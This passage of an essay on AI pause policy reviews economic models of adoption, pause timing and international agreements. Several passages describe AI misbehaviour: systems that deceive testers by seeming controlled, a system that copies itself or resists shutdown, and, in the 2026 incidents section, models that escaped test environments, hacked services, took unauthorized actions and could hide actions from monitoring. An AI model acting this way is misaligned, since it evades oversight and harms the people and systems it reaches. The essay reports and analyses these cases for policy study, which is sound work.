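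In their example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, and a flawed technology causes disaster after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that use it can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

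In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the first sectors switch to it after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. Slower adoption makes sense because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them.

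Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt the technology too early, because firms bear only part of the damage. They suggest that governments could ban it in the most vulnerable sectors until the danger has fallen far enough, while leaving other sectors free to use it.

These results depend on the assumption that people find out over time whether the technology has a flaw, however few sectors use it. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mainly to keep the model simple, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. They acknowledge that early adoption might either increase the danger or speed up learning, and leave that question to future work.

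### Learning by deployment

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a technology whose harms people discover only by using it. The chance of noticing a harm after one period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so people learn nothing about its harms if nobody uses it.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 30. The expected damage is 10.5, so someone who could learn nothing more would never adopt it. But if people can reverse the decision, they should adopt it everywhere immediately. They expect to lose 0.5 in the first period. By the second period they know whether it does the damage, and they keep it only if it is harmless, which is worth 6.5 on average, so their expected total gain is 6.

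If the decision is irreversible, full adoption would lose 0.5 in each period. The best choice is to adopt the technology in about 46% of the economy, which is worth about 1. A person who thinks AI is probably a bad bet may therefore still want some of it now, to find out whether they are right.

With these figures, this surprising result holds only when the chance of harm is between a third and about 38%. Above that, never adopting the technology is better. The manuscript gives a higher limit, but it leaves out the comparison with never adopting. Below a third, people would adopt the technology even without learning more, and irreversibility should make them more cautious. At a 25% chance of harm, they should start by adopting it in about three-quarters of the economy.

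Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers discover harms without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes how much AI people should adopt in the first period, compared with learning nothing. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without learning more.

| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
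|---|---|---|
| Learning by deployment | Everyone should adopt more | Optimists should adopt less, and mild pessimists more |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimists should adopt less, and pessimists should not change |

So the fact that people learn by using AI is an argument against delay if they can withdraw the technology when it causes harm. If they can't, it supports faster adoption only for a mild pessimist, who would otherwise not adopt AI at all.

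Even a mild pessimist may prefer to wait for laboratory research. In the example with a 35% chance of harm and no way to reverse course, partial adoption was worth about 1. Waiting is worth more than that if researchers have at least a 22% chance of detecting the harm, and it is worth 3 if they have a 50% chance.

### Which kind of learning fits extinction?

People often learn about the ordinary harms of a technology by deploying it. Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he points out that information technology and the internet raised similar fears. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives false answers, but they can't easily predict there how millions of people will respond to it.

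Both models use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even if students turn out to be learning less. Gans replies, in effect, that a short trial might show only that students lose motivation, while years of use might also bring personal tuition. Both points are plausible. A school system could learn something by trying language models in some schools first, without committing every student to them.

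Gans's planner is still there in the second period and can limit the damage. Extinction is different because the first evidence of the harm may be the extinction itself, which would leave nobody to use that evidence. Gans sets catastrophic risk aside, saying that people mostly associate it with a future artificial general intelligence rather than with today's systems.

People could still learn about the danger from deployment if smaller failures came first. A system might try to copy itself or avoid being switched off while it was still weak enough for people to stop it. Developers could then study the failure before building anything stronger. This is the best argument for learning by deployment when the risk is extinction, but it holds only if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones and people respond to the warnings.

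Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that some harm is permanent, as extinction would be, but it does not fit extinction in other ways. Damage in their model grows with the number of sectors that use the technology, whereas a single laboratory might cause an existential catastrophe. They also treat every year without a disaster as reassuring, but disaster-free years with weak systems may be little evidence about a system that can outwit people.

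Gans says that lab learning works when a technology behaves in the laboratory as it does in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI systems might deceive people by appearing to be under control when they are not. A system that behaved well only during tests would mislead researchers, so a supporter of delay must explain how they could detect such behaviour.

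In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. They recommend a speed limit that caps how far a company can scale up in each period, with the regulator adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

It has been proved that no rule guarantees society a better result than a speed limit when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how its interests differ from society's. The company tends to go too fast because it gains more than society from success, or loses less from disaster. If it stays below the limit, it does so to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from that caution too. This is a good reason for a regulator to set a maximum speed and let companies go slower. It doesn't determine how high the limit should be, and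 a limit of zero for a year would be a pause.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. This is evidence that the losses from a pause in 2023 would have outweighed what people learned from it. But the risk in question comes mostly from systems that nobody had built by then, and people who face an irreversible loss have to decide before they know the outcome.

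### A pause that teaches nothing

In the two-period example, nobody used the technology during the wait, so waiting without learning did no harm beyond the lost benefit. But AI companies would keep running their existing systems while they waited, and these could be dangerous too.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what this means for a pause. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not Joshua Gans.) Gan starts from an example by the AI Futures Project, which covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. In the example, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan stresses that these numbers are judgements rather than estimates, and surveys of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe much lower.

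He distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a system of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from building a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much stronger the system is. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

Safety research lowers both for every later system. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, w the monthly hazard of the present system, and m the rate at which safety research lowers later hazard. If development afterwards continues just as it would have done, another month of pause makes people safer when

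mA > w.

If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. At the start of the 18 months, Gan's figures are 1.39 for A, 0.086 for m and 0.002 for w. A month of pause then removes about 0.12 of hazard (A × m) and adds only 0.002 (w). Later, less danger lies ahead and the present system is more dangerous, so the value of a month's pause falls, becoming negative just before month 16.

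If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and only w remains. A year's pause at the start would then raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 75.7%. The increase is small because the first system is not very dangerous, but a pause near the end would raise the chance far more.

Slowing development throughout is also harmful in this case. Gan considers a rule that leaves 7.7% of computing power for research on stronger systems. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research has no effect, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system. Making researchers use older AI models as assistants would add 16.8 points, since most of that delay comes late.

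If safety research works as well as Gan assumes in his main scenario, a year's pause at the start, with the research computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But he derived his learning rate from a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation could bring the risk down to about 40%. Gan treats that as the effect of a year's pause, which implies that each month of research removes 8.3% of the later hazard that remains, or almost two-thirds over a year. In Bostrom's middle case, the risk falls by only a tenth a year, and nobody has measured the true rate.

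Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both safety and speed by capping the monthly hazard at about 5% and allowing no more than a year's delay, so that a rival country would not overtake. Without any safety work, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve it almost six times. Even if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

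He also describes a policy that does keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety, then develops stronger systems at the original pace while using all its spare computing power for safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8% or less. Customers would receive no service until development finished, and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

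Bostrom prefers a short pause just before release, but under Gan's main assumptions the best time to pause is at the very start, because knowledge gained then protects against every later system. A later pause is better only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost along the way, the best pause begins a little after month nine and cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. The disagreement is thus about how well early safety methods work on later systems, which researchers could test.

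### Computing power that keeps growing

The analysis so far assumes that the laboratory returns from its pause to the same path as before. But companies may keep buying chips while they wait. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that pauses for a year returns with four times as much. Because extra computing power has diminishing returns, it then does research only about twice as fast.

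The laboratory then spends fewer months with each of the later, more dangerous systems, which can reduce the total hazard even if nobody learns anything during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The laboratory makes up much of the lost time and finishes 5.2 months late.

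For someone who counts only people alive now, a 5.2-month delay at a risk of 75% is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, which this pause easily does. The start date is crucial, however, because the danger of waiting grows with the ability of the system the laboratory is holding, while the time saved afterwards is worth about the same whenever the pause begins. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk if nothing is learned from it.

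This is a weak basis for a pause. It requires companies to keep buying chips while they are forbidden to build stronger systems, and they might buy fewer. It also assumes that a leap in ability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Many supporters of a pause believe a faster leap is more dangerous, because developers have less time to notice that something is wrong. If they are right, the computing power that accumulates during a pause could increase the risk afterwards. The AI Futures Project gives the same warning about chips left unused during an international agreement. The accumulated computing power is much less of a problem if laboratories use it for safety research during and after the pause.

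It also makes a joint pause harder to maintain. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), considers two rival countries that both stop building stronger systems. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement in secret. Its computing power grows during the pause even if it keeps its promise, so after two years it could catch up in 5.74 months. The leader has less and less time to discover any cheating and respond.

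Each country must therefore spend more on inspections to deter the other, until the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that each can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and if inspections cost half as much, it can last 31.8. If they cost twice as much, the agreement is not worth signing. These figures depend on assumptions about what each government values, so they are only illustrative. Still, the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, about twice as long as the agreement would last even with the cheaper inspections.

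## Can a delay be undone?

Advocates of waiting assume that people can still launch AI after a delay, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. If governments postponed superintelligence for five years, the science would still exist afterward. But some losses during the wait are permanent for the people who suffer them, and a pause could change politics in ways that outlast it.

### What people lose by waiting

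People who die during a delay permanently lose whatever AI could have done for them, but humanity can still benefit from AI later.

Most other benefits would still come, but later. If a delay pushes back faster growth by a year, people will be poorer than they would have been and will stay a year behind. That loss is permanent, but it is a small part of the total if the benefits last for centuries. A company that loses its customers to a rival during a delay may never recover, but the customers still get the product.

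A delay could also leave time for a catastrophe that AI would have prevented. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety work would reduce that by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add only about 0.0001 points a year, so they are no reason to hurry. He was more worried about engineered pathogens and other future technologies, and concluded that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the danger from AI is large compared with the rest. His figures for AI are guesses, but even if safety work were a hundred times slower than he thought, it would still remove more risk each year than natural dangers add.

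### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits. People could recover from many of these harms. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave governments less willing to pause when it would help. Badly designed rules may burden laboratories with paperwork without making anything safer. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may not listen to the next warning. A campaign may also push AI companies to play down the danger and sideline their safety researchers.

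Other items on the list are harder to reverse. Work may go underground or move to less careful companies and countries. If a ban exempts national security, the work moves into military programmes, where the public sees less and someone might use AI to seize power. Governments may need strong systems of control to enforce a ban, which could make the future more totalitarian. A moratorium that people accepted as brief may become permanent.

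Bostrom suggests two ways a delay could become endless. People often accept an unpleasant step at a distance and balk when it is close, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. Leaders who felt this way about launching a superintelligence would postpone it again each time the date arrived. Alternatively, the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then others who also prefer to wait may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, so he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that controls the timing.

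We can add this danger to the earlier test for a one-year delay. Let q be the chance that the pause never ends within the lifetime of people alive today. Waiting is then better when

(1 − q)(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p,

where m is the share of people who die in a year and d is the risk reduction from the delay. The formula treats people who live under a lasting ban as gaining nothing from AI.

| Chance that the pause never ends (q) | Points it must remove at p = 10% | Points it must remove at p = 50% |
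|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 6.0 |

q and m enter the formula in the same way, so a chance of a lasting ban above about 0.75% matters more than all the deaths during the year. If p and q are both 10%, even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would fail the test. A critic who counts only people alive now would therefore do better to argue about q than about the deaths.

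For someone who counts future generations, a ban is much less serious, because humanity would survive and could lift it after a century or two. Even a permanent ban would be no worse than going ahead if p were 50% and a future without superintelligence were half as good as one with it. A permanent totalitarian state would be far worse, because it would be an existential catastrophe in the wide sense. But going ahead could also lead to one if a few people controlled the superintelligence.

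The size of q depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it comes from a popular movement against AI. An international prohibition with tight enforcement is the most likely to become permanent, since work could not continue anywhere. He gives no probabilities, but past moratoria offer some evidence.

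### Moratoria that ended, and one that lasted

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because bacteria carrying the new genes might spread disease. Scientists voluntarily held off until February 1975, when researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. Some experiments started seven months late, and laboratories had to follow strict precautions for several years. The research still brought benefits, including human insulin made by bacteria, which reached American patients in 1982.

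This is the most encouraging precedent, but it differs from AI in important ways. Berg and his colleagues belonged to a small field that depended on public grants and had almost nothing to sell. They could also make the work safer by using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and they could test those bacteria at little risk. In the same years the Soviet Union, which did not share their restraint, was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The moratorium did not cause this, but an AI programme could likewise continue in secret despite a public agreement.

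A short pause in research can last longer than planned, as happened with work on dangerous viruses. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and it lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This pause affected 21 projects at first, but officials later let ten continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such projects case by case. The remaining projects were delayed by up to three years, and nobody can say what they would have found. In May 2025 a presidential order again stopped federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

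The funding pause resembles a government moratorium on AI because the research it covered might have caused a worldwide disaster, and three years of debate did not settle how likely that was. But officials could stop the American projects by withholding grants, and the pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. AI companies pay for their own research, so a government would have to forbid it to stop it.

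Spain's moratorium on nuclear power became permanent. In 1984 the Socialist government stopped work on five reactors, when electricity companies were deep in debt and demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected. A 1994 law cancelled all five. Customers paid more than €4 billion in compensation through their electricity bills, finishing in 2015. Other reactors kept running, but Spain has not started a new one since.

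Spain's halt to reactor building comes closest to a ban on AI in the amount of private money at stake and in its mix of economic and safety reasons. But Spain could burn coal and gas or buy electricity from France, which kept building reactors, so it gave up much less than a world that renounced a cure for ageing. The Spanish companies were also in financial trouble and received compensation, whereas AI companies would have strong reasons to press for an end to a ban.

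We can't estimate q from a handful of famous cases, but they suggest that a moratorium ends sooner when researchers find a safer way to work, and lasts longer when the public can manage without the technology.

### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company used the two weeks to isolate its training systems, extend its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. OpenAI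 restarted the largest run on 28 August.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

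Anthropic paused less of its work. After disclosing three incidents in July, it halted outside cyberattack tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review and others a new version of its monitoring software.

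The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate. One commentator, in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, thought that Anthropic's pause in training was plausibly a lot more expensive than its halted tests, but smaller than OpenAI's pause. The time lost is easier to judge. If OpenAI's 11-day pause had postponed superintelligence by 11 days, it would have needed to remove about 0.02 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile at p = 10%, counting only people alive now. The actual delay was probably shorter, since other companies carried on.

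OpenAI did learn something during the pause. The Tribune reports that, in tests, AI agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. It also barred its training systems from the internet, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

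None of these pauses came close to becoming a lasting ban, which fits the view that a company's own pause is self-limiting. The greater worry is that such pauses end too soon. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

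### Losing a lead

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's means of controlling it. It rolled back this pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic still paused some training a few months later, when it had evidence of a specific failure and could fix it within weeks.

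Critics of a pause apply the same argument to countries. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to plans by the Chinese technology company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

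How soon would a country lose its lead? In Gan's example of two rival countries, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down. With G for the gap, a for the speed of the follower's own research and δ for the share of the gap that copying closes each month, the follower draws level after

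(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, if its own research runs at a constant speed. Gan's figures, a six-month lag and 12 months to catch up, imply that about four-fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. Nobody has measured that share. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, and no need to copy, would draw level in 4.4 months.

On these assumptions, the leader can pause alone for up to a year without losing its place. Gan puts the chance that either country causes a catastrophe at 80% if both race, and at 29% if the leader spends the year on safety research. But Gan gets these figures by assuming that the danger ends when the first country builds AI that outperforms top experts, perhaps because that country can then stop the other. If the follower goes on to finish its own dangerous system, the pause only lowers the chance from 99% to 94%.

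Some gentler restrictions do more harm than a pause. When Gan caps the leader's monthly risk, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere rises from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mostly at the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up and has a dangerous system of its own. Better protection of the leader's research would help, since halving the rate of copying allows a pause of about 15 months and cuts the 29% to 18%.

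A short pause by the leader may therefore leave its lead intact, but a long one needs the other country's agreement. Gan finds that a 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than a one-sided pause, with a 27% chance of catastrophe. But the countries can extend a joint pause, and after 24 months the chance falls to 7%. This result again depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance after 24 months is 79%.

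### Would rivals want to stop?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which ruins both states. A state that pauses and wins does so safely. A safe win is worth 1, and C is how bad a loss of control would be on the same scale.

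Suppose that the states are evenly matched, that the loser gets nothing and that a small advantage is enough to make victory likely. Their formulas then give three ranges for C:

| How bad a loss of control is (C) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races, whatever the other does |
| From 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if the other pauses, and races if the other races |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses, whatever the other does |

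A government that thinks extinction is at least nine times as bad as victory is good should therefore stop even if its rival does not. A government that finds defeat almost as bad as extinction will race. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives less of an advantage. A state with a lead large enough to win 95% of the time can accept a pause, but its rival will keep racing until C exceeds about 3.9.

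So the objection about China is right only if governments care about winning nearly as much as they fear losing control, or don't trust each other to stop. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which they also cite.

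The model also makes a moratorium look too easy. In it, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, so a joint pause removes all the danger without any loss of life or income during the wait. The model can therefore show that two states might both prefer to stop, but not that stopping is worth the delay. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

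### How long an agreement could hold

In the middle range of the table, each country will pause only if it can catch the other cheating in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other races. A joint pause is therefore worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on inspections.

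Inspections don't have to be very reliable at first. If a government that cheats has a 32% chance of getting caught before it catches up, and must then go back to racing, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. This deters a government that cares only about its average payoff, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. Inspectors must work faster as computing power grows, which is why the agreement in the main example holds for only 18.9 months.

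That figure depends heavily on Gan's assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

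He admits that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that companies keep buying chips at the same rate and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. The last assumption matters a great deal, because in his simulation a leader that ignores the cheating for the full 36 months still builds the strongest AI first, in month 39.6. So if only the final result counts, the follower gains nothing by cheating.

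The payoffs also assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, well below the 80% in the rest of the paper. With the higher figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer cheating with a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed instead starts at 25%, the countries gain so little from the pause that they won't pay for inspections beyond the first few days. Repeated negotiations could make the agreement last longer.

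A critic who fears both that an international pause would fall apart and that it would last forever needs to say which kind of pause he means. Gan's agreement falls apart because either country can leave it, whereas a permanent ban requires a body strong enough to stop countries from leaving.

A fixed end date would help with both problems. By Gan's figures, inspections deter cheating until month 18.9, when the follower still needs about seven months to catch up. If the pause ends within those seven months, the leader restarts before a cheating follower can overtake it. A pause of about two years could therefore hold throughout, although his model doesn't include what a country might gain by cheating near the end. Governments would also have to make a new decision to extend the pause. They might still do so, as the flu researchers did when their 60 days ran out.

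## Has the burden of proof moved?

A burden of proof is one side's duty to produce evidence, and if no evidence appears, the other side prevails. A pause with a fixed end date puts the burden on those who want to extend it, while a ban that lasts until scientists agree that AI is safe puts it on those who want to lift the ban. The two policies could begin on the same day for the same reasons and differ only in what happens if nobody proves anything, since the pause would then end and the ban would continue.

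People use "burden of proof" in three ways. In argument, the burden falls on whoever has to give reasons before anyone else need take a claim seriously. In decisions, it depends on the default, meaning what happens if nobody offers proof. In law, it concerns who must file what, and with whom.

American drug law shows that a company can bear the burden of proof while the default still favours it. After a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe. This put the legal burden on the company, but it could start selling after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the American market by finding the application incomplete each time the 60 days were about to run out. Congress reversed the default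 in 1962, and a new drug now stays off the market unless the agency approves it.

### How much evidence a great harm needs

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price wrote a reply that summer with Matthew Connolly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) then turned the reply into a general rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

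Price complains that the editors dismissed the worried scientists without assembling comparable expertise on the other side, and also questioned the scientists' motives. He doesn't claim the scientists are right, but he thinks anyone who wants to set aside an existential risk needs to be extremely sure, because wrongly ignoring one would do so much harm.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster rockets, had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and the night before the launch they argued for a delay. A NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol. When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The burden of proof had changed without anyone announcing it. One of those managers, Robert Lund, later told the official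 inquiry that engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was unsafe, and couldn't.

Price also recalls that NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The size of the harm does affect how much evidence people should ask for. Suppose that restricting something harmless loses F, and that failing to restrict something harmful loses M. Restricting is the better choice when the probability of harm is above

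F / (F + M).

A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is more than 10/11, or about 91%. For emergency room doctors, sending a sick patient home is worse than admitting a healthy one, so they admit many patients who turn out to be healthy. Price takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas.

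For a one-year delay that would make AI completely safe, F is the 0.75% of people who would die during the year, and M is the other 99.25%, whom a catastrophe would kill. Someone who counts only people alive now would therefore favour the delay if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.75%. If the delay would remove only a tenth of the danger, that threshold rises to about 7%.

Price suggests a much lower figure. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, and he treats that as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. If we count each year with advanced AI as one flight, that limit equals the 0.001% per century that Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed. Yet for someone who counts only people alive now, removing a one-in-ten-million risk entirely would justify a delay of about seven minutes.

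A one-in-ten-million chance of death from AI would still justify some research. If a life is worth $10 million, as Jones assumed, removing that risk is worth a dollar a person, or about $340 million for the United States. Price's rule is therefore strong as a claim about the burden of proof in an argument, since listening to a warning and studying it take little time or money. It can't settle the burden of proof for a decision, because how much evidence people need depends on what they propose to do about the danger. Counting future generations would greatly lower the bar for a delay.

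The rule also applies to the dangers of a pause. If unlikely disasters deserve attention, so does the chance that a worldwide ban ends in permanent totalitarian rule, and supporters of a ban can't dismiss it as speculation. To tell serious warnings from idle ones, Price advises listening to experts, so far as we can tell who they are. That advice helps less when AI experts and superforecasters disagree by a factor of eight.

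### Should developers have to prove safety?

Yampolskiy goes further than Price. He argues that developers bear the burden of proving their AI will be safe, "just like with any other product or service". They would have to show that it will stay safe for as long as anyone uses it, whatever its abilities and however it learns or people customise it.

The comparison with other products is inexact. A company can sell a chair without prior approval, and a customer who gets hurt usually has to show that the chair was defective. Drugs and airliners are exceptions because legislators decided that their dangers justified a different default. The dispute is over whether AI should be treated like chairs or like airliners.

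Yampolskiy admits that his standard is very high. He compares meeting it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, which he says has long been known to be impractical. The best he hopes for is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", a test that even a very dangerous system would pass. If nobody can meet the high standard, placing the burden of proof on developers amounts to a permanent ban, and supporters of that burden should defend it as one.

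Others hold that the state has to justify restricting people. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that the benefits are certain, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger exists, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Castro and McLaughlin, writing for a Washington think tank, warn that precaution imposes unnecessary barriers because of exaggerated fears. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who want costly restrictions must justify them.

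This view has considerable merit. Restrictions fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and the losses they cause are hard to see because nobody can point to a cure that was never developed. But McGinnis's advice to wait assumes that regulators will learn what they need in the meantime. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, which can test unreleased systems that outsiders never see. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, made this point in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof because the party causing a threatened harm may hold most of the information about it.

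Weeramantry's reason supports making companies hand over what they know, but it doesn't by itself support banning whatever they can't prove safe. A government could require the evidence and still keep the burden of showing that a restriction is worthwhile.

A stricter arrangement is the safety case, a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain adopted it for oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. A platform's operator has to write a safety case and may not run the platform until the regulator accepts it. The operator has to identify the major hazards and show that it has reduced the risks from them as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas Yampolskiy would demand proof of safety under every imaginable condition.

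Britain could draw up such a rule because engineers understood fires and gas leaks well. Nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough for a system that might behave well only during testing.

### Precaution in international law

Druzin and colleagues rest their case for regulating AI on the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off "cost-effective measures" just because scientists are still uncertain. That rule removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not settle whether a government may act, must act, or must stop an activity until somebody proves it safe.

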